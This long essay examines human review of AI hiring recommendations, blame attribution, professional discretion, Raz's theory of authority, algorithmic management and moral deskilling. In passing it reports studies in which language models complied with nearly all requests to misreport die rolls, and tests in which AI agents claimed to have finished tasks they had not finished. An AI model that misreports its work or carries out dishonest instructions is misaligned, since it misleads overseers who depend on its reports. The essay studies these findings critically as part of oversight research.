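Suppose the company responds to the complaint from the applicant ranked 400th by hiring a reviewer to check the model's recommendations. She gets 200 files a day and works for eight hours without a break, so she has 144 seconds for each. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she gets ten wrong ones a day. If she catches 30 per cent of those, she corrects three and approves the other seven.

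The company can now truthfully say that a person reviews every file, but the error rate has only fallen from 5 to 3.5 per cent. Even that reduction assumes that she never overrules a correct recommendation. If she overrules four of the 190 correct ones, she adds four errors and removes three, so the company would have made fewer mistakes without her.

More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

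*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 5 per cent and *c* at 30 per cent, *f* has to stay below about 1.6 per cent. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. Interviewing a weak applicant takes up an hour of the company's time, whereas unfairly rejecting a strong one can deprive her of the job.

The most obvious improvement is to give the reviewer more time. Spending three minutes on each of the 200 files would take ten hours, so she would have to review fewer. She could spend 12 minutes on each of the 40 files where the model seems most likely to be wrong. If those 40 contained six of the ten errors and she caught five, she would do better than by glancing at all 200. The company would then have to admit that the software alone had decided the other 160.

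Extra time won't help her much if she can read only the score. Like the staff in Allegheny County, she needs evidence of her own, in this case the application and perhaps a way to contact the applicant. An explanation of the score can help, but Ahmed and colleagues warn that long explanations can overload busy reviewers and make them more inclined to accept the advice.

She must also be competent to judge what she reads. The experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often than the beginners, but still too often. A reviewer of job applications rarely finds out how the people she rejected would have done, so she may not improve with practice. She could lose skill if she leaves most of the judging to the model.

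A reviewer who spots a mistake needs the authority to change the result and must be able to use it without being penalised. The care reviewers at UnitedHealth may have had that authority, but they reportedly risked discipline if they departed from nH Predict's estimates. Extra work can also act as a penalty. If overruling the model means filling in a form, while agreeing takes one click, a reviewer with 144 seconds per file has a strong reason to agree.

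These five conditions (time, information, competence, authority and freedom from penalty) also help us judge whether a reviewer who approves an unfair rejection is to blame or is a scapegoat. The company can test its review process by planting a few bad recommendations each week, as Wiles and colleagues planted errors in documents, and counting how many the reviewer catches. It should use the results to improve her conditions first, because punishing her for each miss might teach her to overrule the AI more often.

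### Feeling responsible and being blamed

A reviewer may accept responsibility without acting on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* distinguishes legal and moral responsibility from a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions could affect others. It reports a study of what makes drivers take back control of self-driving cars. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of their surroundings. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Intentions about driving are only indirect evidence about office work, but they suggest that reminding a recruiter she is responsible may not make her more alert.

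Other studies have measured whom observers blame. The 2026 conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments with 780 people in total. Participants read about a hospital whose AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died as a result. They rated the responsibility of a nurse, the AI system, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

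In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the nurse very similarly in the first two versions and very differently in the third. The abstract reports the size of this difference but not its direction, though presumably people blamed the nurse less when she couldn't stop the system. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed.

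So participants seem to have cared whether the nurse could intervene, but not whether the system needed her approval first. Yet the need for approval can greatly affect how much blame she deserves. A nurse who approves a bad decision has at least been shown the case, whereas one who supervises hundreds of automatic decisions may never have noticed it.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, which concern whose reasons the system responds to and who understands it. This changed how participants rated the IT staff and the board, and the authors conclude that design failures shift blame towards people higher up. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The nurse's rating did not change significantly, so participants apparently held her just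 as responsible when her superiors had given her a badly controlled system, which puts a person in her position in a moral crumple zone.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, used a fictional legal case in which a recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. They divided 300 adults aged 18 to 35 into three equal groups, one for each version of the case. In the first version, AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

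| Role of AI | Human reviewer's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Makes a recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell whether the ratings changed because the AI did more, because the human had less authority, or because he had fewer chances to intervene. These differences may also be why the AI's rating rose here but stayed level in the hospital experiment, which varied the nurse's control. Liu and Li's measure combines blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, and none of their participants were chosen for legal expertise. The records don't show why 18 of the original 318 candidates dropped out of the sample.

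Average ratings measure how much blame participants assign, which can differ from how much is deserved. In the last version, participants held the AI more responsible than the person who confirmed its recommendation, though most philosophers deny that such a system can deserve blame at all. The reviewer may deserve a great deal of blame if he could have read the evidence and didn't bother, or very little if his employer kept it from him.

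Organisations still have good reason to study perceived blame. According to the paper on the hospital experiments, people may not respect rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary. A manager could also exploit these perceptions, for example by overstating the software's role so that an applicant is less inclined to blame anyone at the company.

### Explicit rules and vague goals

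Before an AI system makes a recommendation for people to review, someone has to tell it what to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how the form of those instructions affects honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

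In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

| Who reports | What a participant does to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports a false number | About 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | Specifies which false numbers to report | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chooses examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
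| Machine with a general goal | Turns a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same as in the first study. The researchers had predicted that vaguer instructions would lead to more cheating, because vagueness spares people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. They had not expected honesty to fall even when people gave the machine explicit rules.

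The 15 per cent figure needs some care because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, even for people who moved the dial one notch and may not have thought of this as lying. They got similar results with different labels on the dial and when they compared the average numbers reported. The stakes were tiny, and the die-roll task had no identifiable victim, though the researchers also ran a version about tax evasion in which cheating harmed others.

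A company can instruct a hiring model by rule, by example or by goal. Suppose the head of recruitment wants staff who will not take long periods of leave. She would probably refuse to write a rule that deducts points from women in their early thirties. But she might train the model on the records of employees who never took leave, or tell it to "maximise continuity of service", and get much the same list of candidates. The vaguer instruction would excuse her only if she couldn't have foreseen the result. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, and the most common answers were correct, so people can know what they are asking for without saying it.

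The third study replaced the dial with written instructions. The 390 participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from AI than from humans. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, complied with 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent, according to the working paper by Köbis and colleagues.

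Newer models may behave differently. Adding warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. An organisation can only write such a specific ban if it has already thought of the offence, whereas a human assistant told to throw out the applications of people with sick parents might object even without such a ban.

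### Overseeing AI agents in advance

An AI agent often takes too many small actions for anyone to approve each one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while looking only at overall patterns can reveal a harm too late. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms for the agent's work before it starts.

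That person writes a "normative agenda" with four parts. For a hiring agent, the head of recruitment might first state its purpose, such as finding 20 applicants worth a recruiter's time. She would then set limits on what it may do, perhaps forbidding it to send rejections or search applicants' social media. She would also list considerations it must respect, such as not treating time spent caring for a relative as a weakness. Last, she would say when it must hand a case to a person, perhaps when an application is unlike any it has handled before or when people with career breaks start to cluster at the bottom of the ranking. After each round of hiring, she would review what the agent did and revise the agenda.

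People who inspect an AI's actions have to look at series of actions as well as single ones. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose AI secretary declines meetings for her. Each refusal is sensible on its own, but over a week most of them affect students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She never wrote down that students matter to her, and realises that they do only when she sees the pattern. The applicants with career breaks could be harmed in the same way.

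Under the proposal, we can also tell who should answer when something goes wrong. If the head of recruitment never mentioned career breaks, or never read the agent's logs, she is at fault. If she did both properly and the software couldn't follow her agenda, the supplier has to answer. Both may owe the applicant a full answer, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

Under Kiener's strict answerability, the head of recruitment would have to answer even for harm she could not have foreseen. David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The reply is that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. This seems right for unfair rejections, which any employer should expect, but less convincing for a type of harm that nobody had yet imagined.

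Writing an agenda might also discourage the evasions in the die-roll study, because it makes people state what they want. But participants who gave explicit rules were still less honest than those who reported for themselves, and nobody has yet tested whether a normative agenda does better. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation keeps impressive records without changing what the agent does. They also cite tests in which AI agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so an inspector can't rely on the agent's own account. They think an organisation should wait before using an agent for high-risk work if the agent can't follow an agenda or leave a record that a person can check.

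Their account is deliberately limited to one person who oversees one or more agents. It would need further work to cover several people who share the job, or an institution that does it. The company has a manager who wants candidates with experience of caring for others, a head of recruitment who wants people who stay, and a recruiter who will have to work with the results. Before any of them could oversee a hiring agent in this way, all three would need to agree on whose agenda it follows and who has time to read what it did.

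## Autonomy of the system, of staff and of the people decided about

A hiring agent may work for weeks with little supervision once the head of recruitment has written its agenda. Suppliers call such agents autonomous. We also use the word for a recruiter who makes up her own mind and for an applicant who runs her own life, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

### Autonomous machines and autonomous people

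A robot vacuum cleaner has machine autonomy because it can run all week without help, but it lacks personal autonomy because it has no view about whether floors should be clean.

Suppose a hiring agent rejects the applicant ranked 400th, and the company defends itself like this:

1. The agent is autonomous, because nobody approves its individual steps.
2. An autonomous agent chooses by its own values.
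3. Whoever chooses by their own values must answer for the choice.
4. So the agent must answer for the rejection, and the company need not.

The argument sounds valid only because it uses "autonomous" in two senses. The agent is autonomous in the sense that it works without approval, but we can't infer anything about its values from that. The company has given no evidence that the agent is autonomous in the other sense, which is governing itself by values. Even if it were, the company would still be responsible for giving it the job.

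The word "responsible" can cause similar trouble. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) uses it even for simply causing an outcome, as a storm is responsible for a flood, and concludes that a machine could be called the "directly responsible entity" for its decision. Dignum also wants a clear chain of responsibility from the decision to the system's users, owners and developers, so the phrase isn't meant to excuse anyone. But if the applicant asked who was to blame and the company quoted the phrase, it would only be telling the applicant what caused the decision.

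Giving a machine more autonomy doesn't necessarily leave its users with less, although people tend to assume it does. A clerk who awarded points from a printed table in 1970 used no machine, yet had almost no room for judgement. Software that books interviews by itself takes over no decisions that a recruiter is likely to miss. Whether a system reduces her autonomy depends on which decisions it takes over and whether she can still act on her own reasons in the rest.

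### Professional discretion

Employers can usually tell staff what to do and how to do it. Engineers claim more freedom over how they work, partly because a manager without their training can't judge whether a beam is strong enough. They also have duties to people outside the company, such as those who will walk under the beam. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires engineers to serve their employers as faithful agents. But it also requires them to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property.

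The textbook *Engineering Ethics*, by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, divides decisions between managers and engineers. Managers should decide matters such as cost, schedules and marketing, as long as they do not force engineers into unacceptable technical or ethical compromises. Engineers should decide questions that need technical expertise or concern public safety. By this standard, the managers who overruled the engineers before Challenger's last flight made a decision that belonged to the engineers.

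The same division works fairly well for AI tools. Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a patient home. The hospital can choose the software, limit the number of beds, and require the doctor to read each recommendation and record her reasons for any disagreement. It should not require her to certify that the patient is well enough to leave when she thinks he isn't. Likewise, a firm can tell an engineer to use design software that suggests lighter beams, but she has to be satisfied that the beams will hold before she puts her seal on the drawing.

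The recruiter has a weaker claim to discretion than a doctor. She usually has no licence to lose, and her skill at judging applicants is real but hard to verify. She owes applicants fair treatment, but so does everyone else at the company. The company can therefore restrict her judgement more than a hospital can restrict a doctor's, for example by making her ask every candidate the same questions. It still can't expect her to help with a rejection she can see is unfair. If her job becomes passing on the system's list, she may also lose something that matters to her, even if no professional code protects it.

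### Raz's test for deferring

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff would have been inclined to say that a recruiter or doctor who does what the software recommends has given up her autonomy. Gur (2024) explains in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Wolff considered authority incompatible with moral autonomy. On his view, an autonomous person decides for herself what she ought to do, and she may do what someone tells her, but never just because they told her.

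The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known reply, which he called the service conception of authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to another's. His answer has two main conditions:

- The person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority guide her than if she did not.
- The matter is one where it is more important to get the decision right than to decide for oneself.

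Raz wrote mainly about law and government, but he applied the same idea to experts. A patient who wants to get well is more likely to do so by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working out her own. She keeps her autonomy when she follows the prescription, because she has used her judgement to decide whom to trust. But most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if an expert could choose better.

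Raz also thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own assessment of the reasons behind it. If she treats the directive as one more reason, she counts some of those reasons twice. Suppose the model has already given Ruth a high score for her long experience. If the recruiter mentally raises that score because Ruth is so experienced, she gives experience more weight than the model does and more than she herself thinks it deserves.

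We can ask whether relying on a hiring model passes the test, even though the model issues no commands and claims no authority. Suppose the recruiter and the model each compare 100 pairs of applicants, and we could somehow find out which applicant in each pair was better.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter right | 60 | 10 |
| Recruiter wrong | 20 | 10 |

She is right 70 times on her own and the model is right 80 times, so she does better by deferring to it. If she overruled the model whenever they disagreed, she would gain 10 correct answers and lose 20.

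But suppose that in six of the 30 disagreements she has evidence the model lacks, perhaps because she spoke to a former employer, and she is right in five of them. If she overrules the model only in those six cases, she gains five correct answers and loses one, and reaches 84. *Against Deference to Authority* (2023) similarly argues that an automatic habit of obeying the law, which a person can break when there is good reason, is likely to lead to better outcomes than a rule that excludes her own reasons altogether.

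Raz could accept some of this. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up 30 numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, we know the total is wrong without redoing the sum. But we could miss an error of thousands. Similarly, if a profile says an applicant has no driving licence but a copy of the licence is attached, the recruiter can correct the profile without reassessing the whole application.

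A model can also pass the test in general but fail it for some kinds of applicant. It may compare people with similar careers very well and still misjudge those who spent time caring for a relative. The recruiter then has good reason to follow the model for applicants with similar careers and to read the carers' applications herself.

The condition about deciding for oneself matters more in medicine. A doctor may rightly defer to software that reads scans better than she can. But a patient has good reason to decide for himself whether to accept a long and painful treatment for the chance of a few more years, even if software could predict which option he would regret less.

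### Where the test strains

Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* discusses a further condition in Raz's account, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani counts this condition against the account. The condition is hard to meet for hiring software, because the company almost never learns how well the people it rejected would have done, so the recruiter has no table of right and wrong answers. A supplier's claim that its model is 80 per cent accurate may mean only that it matches past recruiters' decisions 80 per cent of the time.

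It would help if she could question the advice, as she could question an experienced colleague. But we often rely on advice we can't assess. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, compares following an opaque algorithm to a child obeying a parent who says not to touch the stove. The child avoids a burn without understanding the danger. A bank manager can likewise use software that classes loan applicants by their similarity to earlier borrowers, even if nobody can explain its classifications. Ferreira thinks such guidance can extend what people can do if it reliably serves a worthwhile end. On this view, we should judge it by its results.

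This seems right, but it is much more useful to the bank than to the hiring company. The bank finds out within a few years which borrowers repaid, though not which of the people it refused would have. The recruiter most needs to know whether the process works, and Ferreira assumes for the sake of argument that it does.

Ferreira also admits that people who follow guidance without understanding it are bad at extending it to new cases. The bank manager may notice that good customer reviews help an applicant without knowing how much weight to give them. If the company opens a kind of post for which the model has never scored applicants, a recruiter who has only followed its rankings may have little idea whom to choose. Following opaque guidance also defeats the purpose of activities meant to build understanding, such as education. A company that wants to train its junior recruiters should probably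 let them rank some applicants before they see the scores.

Raz's test is also harder to apply when people disagree about the reasons themselves. If Ruth comes first on one reasonable weighting of experience and Daniel on another, neither ranking helps the recruiter to act better on her reasons. The company may still have a good reason to settle on one weight, so that applicants are treated the same whichever recruiter reads their form. Raz thought authorities often serve people by coordinating them, as a government does when it decides which side of the road everyone drives on. But the company can coordinate its recruiters by choosing any reasonable weight, and the recruiter would then be deferring to her employer's choice, however good the model is.

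The employer might forbid her to depart from the ranking. She then follows it to keep her job, whether or not it helps her to choose well, so we have to apply the test to the ban. In the example with 100 pairs, a ban is better than letting her overrule the model at will, which would bring her back to 70 correct answers, but worse than letting her overrule it only when she has further evidence. The employer could allow this by asking her to write down the evidence and checking later how often she was right. If she is usually wrong, the ban starts to look reasonable.

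She did agree to take instructions when she accepted the job, and that gives the company some authority over her whether or not it is wiser than she is. But her agreement covers only her own freedom. It can't make the ranking fairer to the applicants, just as a doctor's contract can't make it right to discharge a patient who is too ill to leave.

### What surveys of managers and workers found

Much of the evidence about discretion concerns algorithmic management, in which software takes over some or all of a manager's traditional tasks. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises its 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, covering 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to penalising poor work. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm used at least one. The share averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany,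 Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan. Some of this software is quite simple and involves no AI.

Sixty per cent of managers who used the tools thought their decisions had improved, which the OECD attributes partly to their greater autonomy. But 28 per cent reported that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent that they could not follow the software's logic. The survey didn't cover the people they manage. A manager may well feel freer because the software now deals with complaints about shifts, while the staff can no longer argue their case to the manager.

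*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which interviewed 70,316 workers by telephone in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Software allocated the working hours of 24 per cent of workers and, according to the Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the tasks of 21 per cent.

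Workers under more algorithmic management reported less autonomy, but the correlation was only −0.05, which means that differences in algorithmic management account for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in autonomy. The correlation is also not adjusted for sector or occupation, and employers may prefer to use such software in jobs that never offered much discretion.

The average does not show the larger differences between groups. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found clearly less autonomy and more stress among the 7 per cent of workers whose employer tracks their location while software directs their work, a combination common in transport. They found the same among the 2 per cent who faced every kind of monitoring and algorithmic management in the classification. They found no significant harm among a further 9 per cent, mostly office staff whose computer activity and performance are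 assessed by software.

Two papers from 2026 examine the same survey. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the harm almost entirely in central and eastern member states, with mostly neutral results in the west. They think labour market institutions explain the contrast. In July, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) reported that algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, fewer chances for breaks and more stress, especially where software controls how people do their tasks and how fast. Results tended to be worse for people subject to several such practices. Because both papers use the same data, they refine the earlier findings but cannot independently confirm them.

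Studies of particular groups give a bleaker picture. A Swedish study presented by FEPS, a think tank linked to Europe's social democratic parties, found that warehouse workers felt less autonomous the more algorithmic control they were under. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* places 43 per cent of the online platform workers it surveyed under "comprehensive control", meaning they are closely watched and have little say over their tasks. One would expect software to direct people most closely in these jobs, so the results probably don't apply to most offices.

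The recruiter's experience can resemble that of either the managers in the OECD's survey or the warehouse workers, depending on how the company uses the model. If it gives her scores and leaves her time to think, she may well feel freer than before. If it also sets her a target of 60 lists a day and reports every departure from the ranking, her experience is more likely to match what the warehouse studies found.

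### Influence without coercion

Applicants have far less control than staff, and a company can violate their autonomy even if it threatens no one and nobody forces them to apply. Raz's account of personal autonomy, also in *The Morality of Freedom*, requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from manipulation as well as coercion. He illustrates the need for adequate options with a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, but he has no choices that matter.

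Manipulation leaves a person's options open but interferes with how she chooses among them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Suppose the company's recruitment chatbot has learned that applicants who have been out of work for a long time accept lower salaries if they have to reply within an hour, so it gives them that deadline even though the company doesn't need one. An applicant can still refuse, and every statement about the job may be true, but the chatbot has used her anxiety to get an answer that she might not have given with more time. Telling her that the salary is below average would also influence her, but by giving her a reason she could assess.

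Software can also steer people by choosing which options they see. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience for each. Facebook's delivery system showed the advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90 per cent male, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 per cent female. The women who did not see the lumber jobs remained free to apply for them, but had no way of knowing what they had missed. Some steering is acceptable, since nobody could read every vacancy. It is easier to justify when people can see the basis of the selection and search outside it.

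In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that respect for autonomy requires systems that the people affected could reasonably endorse. Whether they could depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people by things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and how it distributes the burdens. The book discusses two teachers in Tennessee, one of physical education and one of art, whose evaluations depended partly on test results in subjects they did not teach. One missed a bonus and the other lost her eligibility for tenure, though neither could have changed those results by teaching her own subject better.

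The applicant ranked 400th was in a worse position than the teachers, because she didn't know that a career break would lower her score. If she had known, she might have explained the break in her application or applied elsewhere. But she could not have removed it, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to have left her sick father to score higher with a future employer's software.

People often lose jobs because of things they can't change, and this doesn't always infringe their autonomy. An opera can reject a singer without a good voice because it needs good voices, and even the disappointed singer could accept that criterion. The applicant has no such reason to accept a penalty for her career break. If many employers use the model, it also narrows her whole range of options, which one prejudiced manager could not do.

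Companies also worry that applicants will game any criteria they publish. This concern is fair if the model scores applicants on particular words in a CV, but if it scores them on typing speed, those who practise become faster typists, which benefits the company. A criterion that stops working once people know about it was probably a poor measure of ability. Whether the company owes each applicant an explanation of her own result is a separate question.

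### When AI gives people more control

The same software can increase people's autonomy. Reading only the top 20 applications takes the recruiter one hour instead of 50. She could use the other 49 hours to talk to applicants and find out what they are good at, which she cannot learn from a score. The company could instead give her 50 vacancies to fill, and she would spend the same 50 hours reading the top 20 applications for each. The time saved increases her autonomy only if she has some say in how to use it.

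Software can also widen people's options. An applicant who has spent two years arranging her father's care may never think of working as a care coordinator until a job-matching tool suggests it. The tool helps her most if it shows the reason for the suggestion and lets her correct it, because otherwise it may then show her only care work.

Perhaps the strongest argument for AI is that bosses can be arbitrary. A supervisor who gives his friends the best shifts has power over the other staff, and they can do little about it. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. Scheduling software that follows published rules could protect staff from such a supervisor, but not if he can change the settings at will or ignore the rules that bind his staff. A hiring model can similarly restrain a manager who dislikes foreign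 accents, but it may repeat his preferences if it was trained on his past hires.

The survey evidence for these benefits is mixed. In the OECD's survey, American managers commonly thought algorithmic management made their decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that workers in manufacturing and finance who use AI tend to be positive about its effect on their performance and working conditions. The sample leaves out anyone who lost a job because of AI, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that staff experience the technology as a loss of control.

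Staff are more likely to benefit if they help to decide how the software works. In the OECD's employer survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms said that their firm consults workers or their representatives. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* tested consultation in a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated system whose design affected both productivity and job quality. The results suggest that consultation can produce designs that serve both, though a simulation can't show whether an employer would keep to the agreed design under pressure. At the hiring company, a consultation like this would include the recruiter but not the applicants, unless the company also invited some of the people it had turned down.

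## Virtue and practical wisdom in AI-supported work

A company can give its recruiter time to think and permission to depart from an AI's ranking of candidates, and she may still pick the top five every time. How she uses that freedom depends partly on her character.

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition define a virtue as a stable disposition to notice, feel and act well. A fair recruiter notices that a two-year gap in a CV could have many causes, is bothered that the applicant might be rejected because of it, and checks the reason. She does this in her fourth hour of reading as well as her first, even when nobody is watching. A recruiter who checks only because her manager is in the room lacks the virtue of fairness, even though her action is fair.

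Good dispositions need practical wisdom to guide them. Kindness alone might lead the recruiter to interview everyone with a sad story, and honesty alone might lead her to tell an applicant exactly what his referees wrote. With practical wisdom, she can see what matters most in a particular case. She might ask to see the applicant ranked 21st if he scored only a tenth of a point below the 20th, but not if the gap was large.

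### Where codes of conduct run out

Charles Harris, a co-author of the textbook that divides decisions between managers and engineers, later made the case for virtue in *The Good Engineer* (2008). He describes decades of "preventive ethics", when the profession tried to protect the public from misconduct and harmful technology, mainly through negative rules. Harris thinks such rules cannot adequately cover four parts of being a good engineer: sensitivity to risk, awareness of technology's social context, respect for nature, and commitment to the public good. For example, it is harder to write a rule that makes an engineer curious enough to find a danger than one that forbids her to hide it.

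It is also hard to write rules for matters of degree. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Moral Virtues of Engineering* describes an engineer's courage as being neither too cautious nor too confident, and no code can specify the right balance in advance for each bridge.

Some evidence suggests that codes of ethics have little effect by themselves. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) cites an experiment in which ethical principles had no significant influence on software developers' decisions. He also cites research suggesting that professors of ethics behave no better than other people, which casts doubt on whether teaching ethical theory improves conduct.

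But rules give people grounds for complaint that virtues don't. If the company has promised to read every application that shows a career break, a rejected applicant can complain that it broke its promise. Complaining that the recruiter lacked practical wisdom would not help her. Harris's argument is a good reason to want more than rules, but it doesn't remove an applicant's need for them.

### How moral skill could fade

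Moral deskilling is the loss of the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice, as Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, explains. He credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In an early version of the argument, about soldiers and autonomous weapons, Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warned that the risk remains even if a person supervises the machine and can intervene. Applied to decision support, the argument runs roughly like this:

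1. People acquire and keep practical wisdom by repeatedly making moral judgements and getting feedback on them.
2. Decision support takes over many of these judgements and weakens the feedback.
3. So people who rely on it practise less and learn less from what they do.
4. So their practical wisdom fades, or never develops.

The first premise treats practical wisdom as a skill. Aristotle compared the two because people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. But he also distinguished them, since someone who misspells a word on purpose may be an excellent speller, while a recruiter who is unfair on purpose is not a fair person. He also remarked that people can forget a purely intellectual ability but not practical wisdom. If he was right, an experienced recruiter will not lose her practical wisdom after a year of using software, though she may get out of the habit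 of exercising it. The argument is more worrying for a junior recruiter, who may never acquire it.

The second premise depends on which judgements the software takes over. The company's model spares the recruiter from reading 980 applications, but she would have made most of those decisions quickly, and reading the 600th form of the week does little to develop wisdom. The company could have her read only the applications with career breaks, so that she practises on the cases that most need judgement. However, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation often takes the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hard ones, for which they are then out of practice.

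Recruiters rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done, so they never had much of this feedback to lose. If skill in judging candidates requires it, they may not have had that skill either. Software that sends rejections by email does remove a more personal kind of feedback, because a recruiter who turns someone down over the telephone hears his disappointment and may have to answer an awkward question.

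New skills may replace the old ones. *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024) reports Nigel Biggar's view that soldiers who use AI may need less physical courage but more prudence. Vallor is less hopeful in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*. Automation has often eventually created new kinds of expertise, but she thinks current conditions may break this pattern because machine expertise, or something that looks like it, will seem a cheaper substitute for human expertise.

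*Carebots and Caregivers*, her paper on robots that help or replace people who look after the old, the young and the sick, also argues that caring has moral value for the carer. A son who looks after his father may learn patience that he would not have learned by buying a robot. This doesn't show that he should refuse the robot, since he may be exhausted and his father may be safer with it.

### What studies of deskilling have measured

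The best-known recent study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered 19 experienced endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out possible polyps during the examination. The doctors then worked with it on some dates and without it on others.

The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. At the later rate, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

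The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the two periods involved different patients. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The result is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall.

A flight simulator study of 16 airline pilots suggests that some skills last better than others (Casner et al., 2014). The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had mostly survived years of automated flying, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this applies to office work, a recruiter may still read a CV quickly but be slower to suspect that a score is wrong.

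Beginners may have more to lose from using AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research for the AI company Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The quiz came soon after the tasks, so it did not measure what the programmers would know after a year on the job.

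None of these studies measured moral skill. Researchers can count the adenomas that doctors find because an adenoma is either there or not, but they cannot count in the same way how often a recruiter notices that a rejection is unfair. Recruiters also make moral judgements at home and among colleagues, whereas endoscopists can practise endoscopy only at work. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Intellectual Virtue of Engineering* discusses Michael Davis's view that an engineer's professional judgement is a skill and not practical wisdom, because practical wisdom applies to every situation in life. On that view, a person could lose professional judgement and keep practical wisdom, or the reverse.

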